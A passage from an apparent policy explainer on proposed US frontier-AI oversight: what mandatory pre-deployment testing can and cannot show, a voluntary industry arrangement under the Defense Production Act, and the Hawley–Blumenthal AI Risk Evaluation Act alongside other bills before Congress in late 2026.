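A 30-day test could work for privacy, since testers can check whether a model reveals personal information. It can't reveal much about job losses, which depend on what employers do with a model and how quickly the economy creates other work. Hassabis himself says that technologists should not settle the economic questions alone. Labour and education agencies are better placed to deal with unemployment, so dividing some AI work among existing agencies makes sense even if Congress also creates a frontier regulator.

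### Bills before Congress in December 2026

The administration could set up part of a FINRA-style system without new legislation. Thomas suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, so that developers could write testing guidelines together. The government could then buy only from companies that followed the approved standards. But compulsory membership and a general power to block releases would need a statute.

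The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the closest bill to a compulsory testing regime. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and provide information on request, including a model's code and weights. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

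The bill does well on information and penalties, but it requires developers to take part in the programme before deployment without requiring a good result. It asks the department to send Congress a plan for a permanent system rather than creating one. The department's national laboratories have relevant scientific expertise, although Thomas objects that the department lacks a regulatory culture and would approach every question from an energy perspective. Hawley and Blumenthal's earlier 2023 framework proposed licensing by an independent oversight body, which *Slaughter* has since made much harder to create.

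The House committee's bill to write the Commerce Department's testing centre into law is more modest because it would keep reviews voluntary. Gadinis mentions two stronger ideas from senators. John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release, while Bernie Sanders wants to pause development until a new cabinet agency is in place. Either would give the final decision to officials the president can dismiss. Any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.
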